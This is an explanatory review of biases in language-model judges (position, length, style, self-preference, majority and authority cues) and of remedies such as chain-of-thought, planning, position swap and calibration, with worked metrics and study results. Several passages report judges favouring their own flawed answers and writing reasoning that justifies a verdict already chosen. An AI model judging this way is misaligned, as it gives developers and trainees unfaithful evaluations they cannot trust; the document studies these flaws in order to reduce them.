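# Chain-of-thought and planning prompts for reducing bias in language-model judges, compared with other methods

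## Language-model judges, their biases and how these are measured

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades the output of other language models. It takes a question, one or more answers and an instruction on what to look for, and returns a verdict. Developers use such judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many older automatic metrics need a reference text and mostly reward resemblance to it. But the verdicts are also affected by things that should not matter, such as an answer's position, length, use of bullet points or supposed author. Researchers call these effects biases. One popular remedy is chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, in which the judge is instructed to write out step-by-step reasoning before it decides. Other remedies have the judge plan its evaluation in advance, warn it about particular biases, or leave it unchanged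 and correct its verdicts afterwards.

### Scores, comparisons and their uses

The two main ways of judging are scoring and pairwise comparison, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) call them in *Justice or Prejudice?*. A scoring judge reads one answer and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one, or a tie if the instruction allows ties. Ye and colleagues consider scoring less reliable when the judge has no reference answer (a trusted solution to compare with), because the judge then has little to base the number on. They test most biases on pairs. Some instructions contain a rubric, a fixed list of criteria such as accuracy and clarity.

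Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by the verdicts of an LLM judge, and many companies use judges to evaluate the output of their own products. Judges also supply reward signals during training, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Many Minds*, and label data used to train other models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) notes that a judge's biases may therefore spread to models trained on its labels. If a judge rewards padding, for example, those models may learn to pad their answers.

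### The main biases

| Bias | What sways the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | An answer's place in the prompt | The judge picks the first answer; after a swap it picks the other one, which now comes first |
| Verbosity bias | Length | Two answers make the same point, and the one with added filler wins |
| Style bias | Formatting | A plain paragraph loses to the same content in markdown, with headings and bullets |
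| Self-preference | The judge's own authorship | The judge puts its own faulty solution above an equally faulty one from another model |
| Majority cue (bandwagon bias) | Alleged popularity | The prompt adds that 90% of people think answer B is better, and B wins |
| Authority cue | Signs of expertise | A wrong answer wins after someone adds a citation to an invented textbook |

Judges differ in the direction of their biases as well as the strength, although some of these names suggest a fixed direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of them, and the first slot in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and a much weaker preference for one slot. The direction can also depend on the layout of the prompt. *Disentangling and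 Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on summaries of news articles and found that most favored whichever slot was next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse the bias.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer can be better. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. After they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, avoided this problem by padding answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. Llama 3.3-70B still strongly favored the long version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the short one.

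Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own answers for their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines the bias as the extra probability that a judge favors an inferior answer when that answer is its own, compared with a similarly inferior one from another model.

### Bias, chance and plain inaccuracy

An unbiased judge can still give different verdicts on the same prompt, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. These random errors tend to average out over many pairs or runs, but a bias remains because it pushes verdicts in the same direction each time. A judge can therefore be very consistent and badly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found the strongest position bias in Qwen 3 8B, a small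 open model. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1, so a test of repeatability alone would have rated it among the best.

A judge can be free of bias and still be inaccurate. One that always answers "tie" has no position or verbosity bias, but it never identifies the better response. Soumik's measurements of position, verbosity and style bias use pairs for which "tie" is the right verdict, so this judge would score perfectly on all of them. Zarei and colleagues address this problem by counting pairs with the same winner in both orders separately from pairs judged "Equal" in both orders, since both kinds are consistent but only the first ranks one response above the other.

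A judge's ordinary errors can also be mistaken for bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and found that Claude Opus 4.6 then picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time. Their main results give accuracy only on the altered pairs. The judge would presumably have got some of the remaining 21.2% wrong anyway, so the figure shows a weakness but not how much of it the additions caused. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the change.

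### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is known to be better. The judge sees each pair in both orders, for a total of 200 calls, and cannot declare a tie.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Correct calls | Calls won by the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner, the better answer | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Same winner, the worse answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
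| First slot both times | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Second slot both times | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 118 |

Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, here the order of the answers. The judge picks the same winner in both orders for 70 of the 100 pairs, so its consistency is 70%. Its accuracy in both orders, the share of pairs on which it picks the better answer twice, is 60%. Its average single-call accuracy is higher, at 150 out of 200, or 75%. The difference comes entirely from the 30 flipped pairs, where the judge picks the same slot twice and is therefore right exactly once, whatever the answers contain. A test with a single call per pair counts, on average, half of these pairs as correct, even though the verdicts on them don't reflect answer quality.

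Consistency does not reveal which way a judge leans. For that Soumik uses a signed bias score,

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers the other),

where the target is whatever the bias would favor: the first slot, the longer answer, the markdown version or the judge's own answer. A score of 0 means no net lean, and +1 means that the target always wins. In the example the first slot wins 118 calls and the second 82, so position bias is 0.59 − 0.41 = +0.18. If the 30 flips had split 15 and 15, consistency would still be 70% but the score would be 0. The two numbers belong together. (Norman and colleagues report the distance of P(first slot wins) from one half, which without ties is half the size of the signed score. The example judge would get 0.09, just under the 0.10 that they treat as severe.)

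Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. With p_o for the observed agreement between the judge and the true labels, and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the example, the better answer comes first in exactly half of the calls, so p_e is 0.5 and κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0, which the always-tie judge gets, means agreement no better than chance.

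Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, and they equate 85% agreement on the benchmark MT-Bench with a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Their general warning is sound, but chance explains only part of this gap. At the one-third chance level they give for MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure excludes pairs that human graders called a tie. Percentages and kappas from different papers are comparable only when both treat ties the same way.

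### Position bias across fifteen judges

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same title as Soumik's, is the largest study devoted to position bias. It covers more than 150,000 verdicts by 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The questions came from MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and from DevBench, a benchmark for software development. Each judge compared the answers of many models with those of a fixed baseline, with each pair shown in both orders.

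Shi and colleagues found that chance could not explain how often judges changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. They sent a sample of the prompts three times each at a high temperature, and the most frequent verdict accounted for more than 85% of the runs for most judges and more than 95% for the best. On MT-Bench, however, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders ranged from only 57% (Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro) to 82% (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

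Their measure of direction, preference fairness, weights the number of flips toward each slot by that slot's share of all flips and then rescales the difference. For two answers without ties, the weights cancel, leaving the signed bias score with its sign reversed, so a positive value means a lean toward the second slot. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo were both 70% consistent on MT-Bench, like the judge in the worked example, but preference fairness was 0.22 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Of the 30 flips in every 100 pairs, then, Claude 3 Opus made roughly 26 toward the second slot and 4 toward the first, while GPT-3.5-Turbo made about 18 toward the second and 12 toward the first.

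The preference for one slot also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.01) but favored the second slot on DevBench (0.22). Prompt length was barely related to consistency. The quality gap between the answers seemed to matter a great deal, with verdicts flipping more often when the answers were closer in quality. This is plausible, but part of the result comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They computed it from the judges' own win rates and counted every flipped pair as a tie, so a judge that flips often makes the answers look closer than they are.

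Other evidence points the same way, though less directly. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries that were nearly paraphrases of each other, without allowing ties, and between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped when the order changed. Soumik allowed ties, showed judges two identical answers, and found position bias of at most 0.04. The two experiments used different judges, so they are not directly comparable, but a judge forced to choose between near-equal answers has little basis for the choice except their position. Newer judges also show less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

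### CALM: changing one thing at a time

Position bias is easy to test because researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing either one. To test for other biases, they have to introduce an irrelevant feature themselves. Ye and colleagues built a framework for this called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which covers twelve biases, and applied it to six judges from 2024.

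A pairwise test starts with a question and two answers, one better than the other. The judge gives a verdict on which is better. Another language model or a fixed template then makes one change to the prompt: it pads the worse answer, attaches a fake citation, rewrites an answer in a fearful tone, or adds a sentence to the instruction about what most people believe. The judge gives a new verdict on the altered prompt and another on the original prompt. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated.

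Repeating a test unchanged shows how many verdicts change by chance, which the robustness rate alone does not account for. Lukassen and colleagues, who reran nine of the twelve tests, therefore subtract the robustness rate from the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. They call the difference the excess, meaning the share of verdicts that the alteration changed beyond those that repetition changes anyway. In the 2024 results, ChatGPT kept 57% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and GPT-4-Turbo kept 82%. But GPT-4-Turbo kept only 86% when nothing changed, so its excess is about 4 points, compared with 34 for ChatGPT. Claude 3.5 had an excess of about 5 points for padding and about 30 for claimed majorities.

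Lukassen and colleagues noticed that CALM's data always show the better answer first, which makes a judge that favors the first position look accurate instead of biased, so they shuffled the order. They also point out that a judge can penalize a cue instead of favoring it. If a judge distrusts padding, padding the worse answer only reinforces a correct verdict, and the bias does harm only when the better answer is padded. CALM padded the worse answer, so its verbosity test could miss judges that dislike length.

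In one of the twelve tests, Ye and colleagues told the judges to solve the question step by step before comparing the answers. Accuracy rose for most judges, by 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and by 7% for Zhipu's GLM-4. The study did not measure whether the judges also became harder to sway. A judge can become more accurate on ordinary pairs and still be swayed just as easily by a fake citation.

### The remedies, and the case for reasoning

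With a chain-of-thought prompt, the judge writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long reasoning trace before any answer, and users can switch this "thinking mode" off in some of these models. A planning judge first writes an evaluation plan, which is a list of checks, and then follows it when assessing the answers. Setting the criteria in advance is intended to make the judge less likely to be influenced by other features of the answers.

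A debiasing instruction is a sentence in the prompt that names a bias and tells the judge to avoid it. Position swap means judging each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and usually counting the result as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. In the worked example, 200 calls would produce 60 correct verdicts, 10 wrong ones and 30 ties. This removes the position bias but leaves the 30 tied pairs unranked.

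Calibration adjusts a judge's scores or probabilities afterwards to match known outcomes, without changing the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), for instance, treats each bias as overconfidence about some group of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family, and corrects for the groups together. Panels combine several judges, or several runs of one judge, by vote or debate, which helps only to the extent that the members do not share the same bias. Developers can also train a judge on examples in which biased verdicts are penalized.

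The argument for having a judge reason before giving its verdict is that language models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An explanation written after the verdict therefore cannot influence it. When the judge writes its reasons first, the verdict is conditioned on what it has noted, such as an arithmetic error in answer A.

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduces bias only if the reasons are good and determine the verdict. Ye and colleagues describe a judge whose reasoning was itself biased, openly preferring answers with citations, even fake ones. A model may also settle on an answer before it starts to write, so that its reasons justify the choice instead of producing it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that this happens often on tasks other than judging.

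Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for such justification in judges by giving five small open models pairs of summaries and varying only the labels that said whether a language model or an older program had written each one. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed heavily with the labels. A prompt that told the judge to work through set criteria did not protect it, and when the researchers padded one summary, this prompt made the verdicts more susceptible than a plain request did. However, the experiment may not have tested reasoning that comes before a decision, because the printed template for the criteria prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second. The most resistant judges first wrote notes with quotations and no verdict, then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

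## Reasons before the score: the first experiments of 2023

In 2023, researchers began testing whether a judge should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They mostly used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and the first version of Claude as judges. Those models and many of the scores below are long out of date, but later studies still use the same benchmarks and prompt designs. Confusingly, papers that year used "chain of thought" for solving the question before grading, for commenting on the answers before a verdict, and for drawing up a list of checks, which turned out to have quite different effects.

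### MT-Bench: order, length and arithmetic

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on topics ranging from writing to math. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. To measure verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

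| Judge | Consistency, default prompt | Consistency, short prompt | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 62.5% | 2 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 38.8% | 21 of 23 |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21 of 23 |

The default prompt already told the judge to begin with a short explanation and to ignore order and length. The short prompt dropped these instructions, yet the number of questions judged consistently differed by only two out of 80 for GPT-4, six for GPT-3.5 and one for Claude. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the warning, but together they did little to reduce position bias.

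The published examples suggest why. GPT-3.5 and Claude both praised a padded answer for its depth and detail, so their explanations were already biased before they reached a verdict. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever came first more detailed. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt had a larger effect, raising GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% and Claude's to 63.7%. But it also made GPT-3.5 favor the second answer instead of the first, and GPT-4 agreed with human graders no more often than before.

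On math questions GPT-4 was consistent 86% of the time, but its consistent verdicts were often wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested three prompts on ten such questions, using answers from two weak open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct.

- With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20.
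- With the CoT prompt, which told it to solve the problem step by step and then compare both answers with its own, it failed 6 times.
- With the reference-guided prompt, it failed 3 times. Here GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing either answer, and then received its own solution as a reference answer.

The default prompt also asked for an explanation, so the drop from 14 to 6 comes from having the judge solve the problem itself instead of commenting on other people's solutions.

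GPT-4 could often solve the problems it misjudged in the 6 remaining failures. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, from −14 to 4, and the first answer gave that number. The second answer correctly derived the range but miscounted it as 20 integers. GPT-4, told to work independently, copied the second answer's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and chose the second answer as the winner. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered 19.

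When a judge is told to think independently, the answers are still in the prompt, so a fluent solution that contains an error can still influence the judge's own solution. The reference-guided prompt avoids this by having the judge solve the problem without the answers in the prompt.

The counts are small, and the 20 verdicts cover only ten questions, so the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The counts also include only one kind of error, so a prompt that made GPT-4 reject more answers overall, including correct ones, would have lowered the failure count too.

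### Separating reasoning from averaging

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested the order of reasons and score more directly. They started from a widely used template in which the judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 10 and then explains the scores. The template included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment. They applied it to 80 questions with answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Swapping the answers changed the outcome on 37 questions with GPT-4 as judge and on 66 with ChatGPT as judge. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

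Their remedy has four steps. The judge first writes its explanation, which they call evidence, and only then gives the scores. It does this several times at a high temperature, and the researchers average the scores. They then split the samples between the two orders, so that each answer's final score is an average over both positions. With k samples in each order, that is

final score = (sum of k scores in first position + sum of k scores in second position) / 2k.

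In the last step, people take over the cases on which the judge seems least certain. Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the 2k separate verdicts,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of verdicts that are wins, ties or losses. If six verdicts all agree, H is 0. If they split three to three, it is 0.69, and if they split evenly over win, tie and loss, it is 1.10. The fifth of the questions with the highest entropy went to human annotators.

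The accuracy figures below are agreement with the majority verdict of three of the authors. Gains are in percentage points over the row above.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gain | ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, explanation after | 52.7% | | 44.4% | |
| Explanation first | 56.5% | +3.8 | 52.6% | +8.2 |
| Average of three samples | 58.7% | +2.2 | 53.2% | +0.6 |
| Average of six samples | 60.9% | +2.2 | 55.6% | +2.4 |
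| Six samples, three in each order | 62.5% | +1.6 | 58.7% | +3.1 |
| Human labels for the most uncertain fifth | 73.8% | +11.3 | 71.3% | +12.6 |

Putting the explanation before the score therefore accounts for 3.8 of the 9.8 points that GPT-4 gained from the automatic steps, and for 8.2 of ChatGPT's 14.3. This change added no cost because the old template also asked for an explanation, whereas taking six samples roughly tripled the cost. But each question is worth 1.25 points, so GPT-4's 3.8-point gain amounts to about three questions. Splitting six samples between the two orders cost no more than taking all six in one order. It also worked better for both judges, as one would expect if the samples share a preference for one slot.

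Part of the gain from human labels comes from how answers were scored. The cost figures imply that three people labeled each uncertain case, and the correct labels are also the majority verdict of three people. If these were the same verdicts, the 16 questions given to people count as correct by definition. Handing over 16 questions at random would then have added about 7.5 points for GPT-4, and choosing them by entropy would account for the remaining 4 or so.

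There is less evidence on position bias itself, which accuracy does not measure. Wang and colleagues report how often verdicts flipped for only one judge, ChatGPT, and only for explanation and three-sample averaging combined. The flip rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0% when ChatGPT scored both answers, but only from 50.0% to 42.5% when it simply named the better one. Much of the first improvement seems to come from how unstable the original scoring template was.

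### G-Eval: generated steps and a weighted score

In March 2023, before either of these papers, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed a different kind of preparation in *G-Eval*, for judges that score one text at a time. The user describes the task, defines the criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds the line "Evaluation Steps:". The model continues with a numbered list: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a logical order, and assign a score. This list then becomes part of the prompt for every summary.

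Liu and colleagues call the list a chain of thought, but the judge only enters a number on a form, without writing any reasoning about the summary. The list is closer to an evaluation plan, except that the model writes one for each criterion rather than for each question.

G-Eval's second idea concerns the number. Judges tend to give whole numbers and to overuse one of them, such as 3 on a five-point scale, which leaves many texts tied. Liu and colleagues therefore weight each possible score i by the probability p(i) that the model assigns to it:

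s = Σ p(i) × i.

Suppose the model assigns one summary a probability of 0.1 for a score of 2, 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 4. The weighted score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. For a second summary, the probabilities of 2 and 4 are swapped, and the weighted score is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.8. A judge that reports only its most likely score would give both summaries a 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each summary and averaged them. For the first summary, a sample of two 2s, twelve 3s and six 4s would also average 3.2.

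On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The best earlier method reached 0.474. Removing the evaluation steps lowered G-Eval's correlation only to 0.500, and removing the weighting lowered it only to 0.502. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.401, so the choice of model mattered far more than either technique.

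Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, repeated the test with ChatGPT and could not confirm that the steps help in general. On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three criteria and lowered it on the fourth. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies, they made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation on the fourth. Chiang and Lee note that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion. They then varied what ChatGPT had to write besides the score. The correlations below are averages over the four criteria in each dataset.

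| Output requested | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Number only, with generated steps in the prompt | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Free answer | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement appeared even when the explanation came after the rating, which weakens the usual argument that reasons help because the verdict is conditioned on them. ChatGPT usually answered the free prompt with only a number, but it still did better than when it was told to give only a number. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model that will go on to justify its rating picks one that is easier to justify, and that such ratings are closer to human ones.

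Wang and colleagues' baseline judge also explained its scores after giving them, and it improved when it explained first. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results, because they considered neither order significantly better, but analysis-first ratings had the higher average in their data too. The order probably has a real but modest effect. Neither G-Eval nor Chiang and Lee's retest measured whether the judge became harder to sway with irrelevant features.

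### LLMBar: when reasoning made judges worse

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a benchmark for exactly that. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers, in each of which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 100 pairs, taken from existing datasets and cleaned by hand, the difference is ordinary. In the other 319, the worse answer tends to look better. The researchers built these adversarial pairs in four ways:

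- For 134 pairs, they searched a dataset for a similar but different instruction. A weak model usually answered the real instruction, and the worse answer was a more polished response to its neighbor. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The correct answer is "96", and its rival is a neat explanation of the general formula that never gives the number.
- For 92 pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the instruction slightly and ChatGPT answered the rewritten version. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", for example, drew an explanation of "bigger fish to fry".
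- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that was meant to look good and be unhelpful.
- The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

They then ran four ChatGPT judges on each candidate pair in both orders, discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample, while human graders on MT-Bench agreed 63% of the time.

The simplest prompt asked for a verdict and forbade any explanation. A second version added rules telling the judge to put faithful execution of the instruction first, not to reward content that goes beyond it, and to ignore the order of the answers. All the other strategies included these rules, so the effect of CoT is the difference between "rules" and "rules + CoT". "Metrics" are up to three questions that the judge writes about the instruction before it sees the answers, and "reference" is the judge's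 own answer, also written beforehand. In "swap", the judge reasons about the pair in both orders and, if the two verdicts conflict, reads both arguments and decides. The table gives percentage accuracy on the adversarial pairs, where guessing would give 50.

| Judge | Verdict only | Rules | Rules + CoT | Rules + swap | Rules + metrics | Rules + reference | Rules + metrics + reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
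| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 32.6 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 38.9 |

CoT lowered GPT-4's score by about 4 points and PaLM 2's by about 10, and raised LLaMA 2's and ChatGPT's by 2 or 3. ChatGPT's scores are low partly because the researchers had kept the pairs that ChatGPT judges got wrong. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the polished answer even more strongly than verdicts given without reasoning did. They don't count such cases, but the observation fits the MT-Bench explanations in which judges praised padding as depth.

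CoT affected position bias more uniformly, making all five judges less consistent when the answers swapped places. On the adversarial pairs, consistency fell from 91% to 88% for GPT-4, from 61% to 53% for ChatGPT, from 72% to 51% for LLaMA 2, from 72% to 40% for PaLM 2 and from 38% to under 12% for Falcon. Random guessing would give 50%, so PaLM 2 and Falcon must have favored one slot. Swapping raised GPT-4's consistency to 96% and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost with CoT.

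The set of rules helped GPT-4 most, accounting for 7.7 of the 9.7 points between its worst and best prompts. Some of this gain is probably not debiasing. The rules state the standard by which LLMBar defines the better answer, and a judge not given this standard may reasonably give some credit for extra detail. Metrics and references added less, but unlike CoT, they never reduced GPT-4's or PaLM 2's accuracy. Like the separately written solution in the MT-Bench math test, they are generated in a call that does not include the answers, so the answers cannot influence them.

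In a smaller experiment with GPT-4, CoT raised accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3% on pairs of answers to two-digit addition problems. It made almost no difference (21.3% and 22.2%) on the same kind of problem in base 9, where the familiar way of adding gives the wrong result, while metrics and a reference together raised accuracy to 93.5%. On instructions that constrained wording, CoT lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 40.4%.

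### What later judges changed

A later comparison of nine debiasing strategies includes LLMBar scores for newer judges. Position bias, which dominated the 2023 papers, is now slight in the newest models. Explicit CoT prompts have also become less useful. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that CoT added very little once the judge had clear criteria. Random sampling still matched human preferences better than always taking the most likely output, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. CoT may still make scores steadier. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on Topical-Chat, detailed instructions made judges more consistent across differently worded prompts, and CoT improved this further.

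G-Eval's weighted score is still used with newer models than those it was built for. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it with GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful or incoherent a model's responses are. The weighted score requires a judge whose probabilities are spread over several scores, and writing reasons before the score may narrow that spread.

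Reasoning models reason before giving a verdict whether or not the prompt asks them to. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten of them on a task much like the reference-guided math test. Each judge saw a very difficult exam question, an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified solution, and decided whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low did not change it.

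The figure somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because for 553 of the 600 questions the correct label was whatever at least 90% of the judge configurations had said. Judges set to low effort also still do some reasoning, and comparing an answer with a given solution requires much less reasoning than solving the problem. Prompts with detailed instructions and examples hardly changed overall accuracy, but they reduced the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points.

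## Planning the evaluation first: Branch-Solve-Merge and EvalPlanner

GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar rose slightly when it used questions it had written before seeing the answers, and fell when it reasoned about the answers themselves. A planning prompt builds on this difference by having the judge read the user's question and write a list of checks before it reads the answers. The judge therefore cannot tailor the list to the longer answer or to whichever answer the prompt shows first. It can still apply the list unfairly, and the list itself may be poor.

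### Branch-Solve-Merge

Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) introduced Branch-Solve-Merge, an early planning judge, in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*. It works in three steps.

1. Branch: the judge sees only the question and lists up to five criteria, with a note on how to check each. For a writing task about a trip to Hawaii, the list included relevance and clarity.
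2. Solve: in a separate call for each criterion, the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on that criterion alone.
3. Merge: the program adds up each answer's scores, and the higher total wins.

The program also uses position swap, so it needs eleven calls for five criteria, one for the plan and ten for the scores. An ordinary judge with position swap needs two.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, which includes verdicts by human experts. They measured position bias as the share of pairs on which the result changed with the order of the answers, and length bias as how often the judge failed to pick the shorter answer when people had preferred it. The table gives the results for writing questions, with the open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat as judge.

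| Method | Agreement with people | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the better answer | 0.43 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Score both answers | 0.45 | 30.0% | 48.9% |
| Plan, then apply all criteria in one call | 0.43 | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| Majority vote over several samples | 0.52 | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% | 39.1% |

Planning alone helped little. When the judge wrote criteria and applied them all in one call, its agreement with people stayed at 0.43 and its length bias barely changed. Position bias fell from 52% to 43%, but simply asking for two scores instead of a winner lowered it to 30%. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring the criteria in separate calls and adding up the results.

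Adding up several scores also averages out noise. On a sample of 100 pairs, position bias fell from 22% with at most two criteria to 12% with up to five. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, though, because a majority vote over the same number of ordinary verdicts left position bias at 36%.

The drop in length bias is harder to interpret. A tie seems to count as a failure to pick the shorter answer, and a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers produces many ties. Less position bias would then lower the length-bias figure even if the judge favored long answers as much as before.

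LLaMA improved even more on some other topics. On science questions, its position bias fell from 59% to 10%, and its agreement with people rose from 0.46 to 0.72. GPT-4 improved much less. On the writing questions, its position bias went from 17.3% to 17.0%, its length bias from 39.1% to 36.8%, and its agreement from 0.59 to 0.62. Branch-Solve-Merge brought LLaMA, the weaker judge, to about the level at which GPT-4 started.

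### EvalPlanner: a plan, its execution and a verdict

In January 2025, a second team led by Saha trained a judge to plan instead of only prompting it to. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the result EvalPlanner. Its output has three parts: an evaluation plan z, an execution e that works through the plan, and a verdict y. For an instruction x and two answers a and b, they write the probability of a verdict as

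p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b).

The sums run over all plans and executions that the judge could write, although in practice it writes one of each. The important term is p(z | x), the probability of a plan given the instruction alone. It does not depend on the answers a and b, so swapping them, padding one or changing the author's name does not affect the choice of plan.

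The other two terms do contain the answers, so bias can still enter when the judge applies its checks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for fixed, fully objective criteria. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own.

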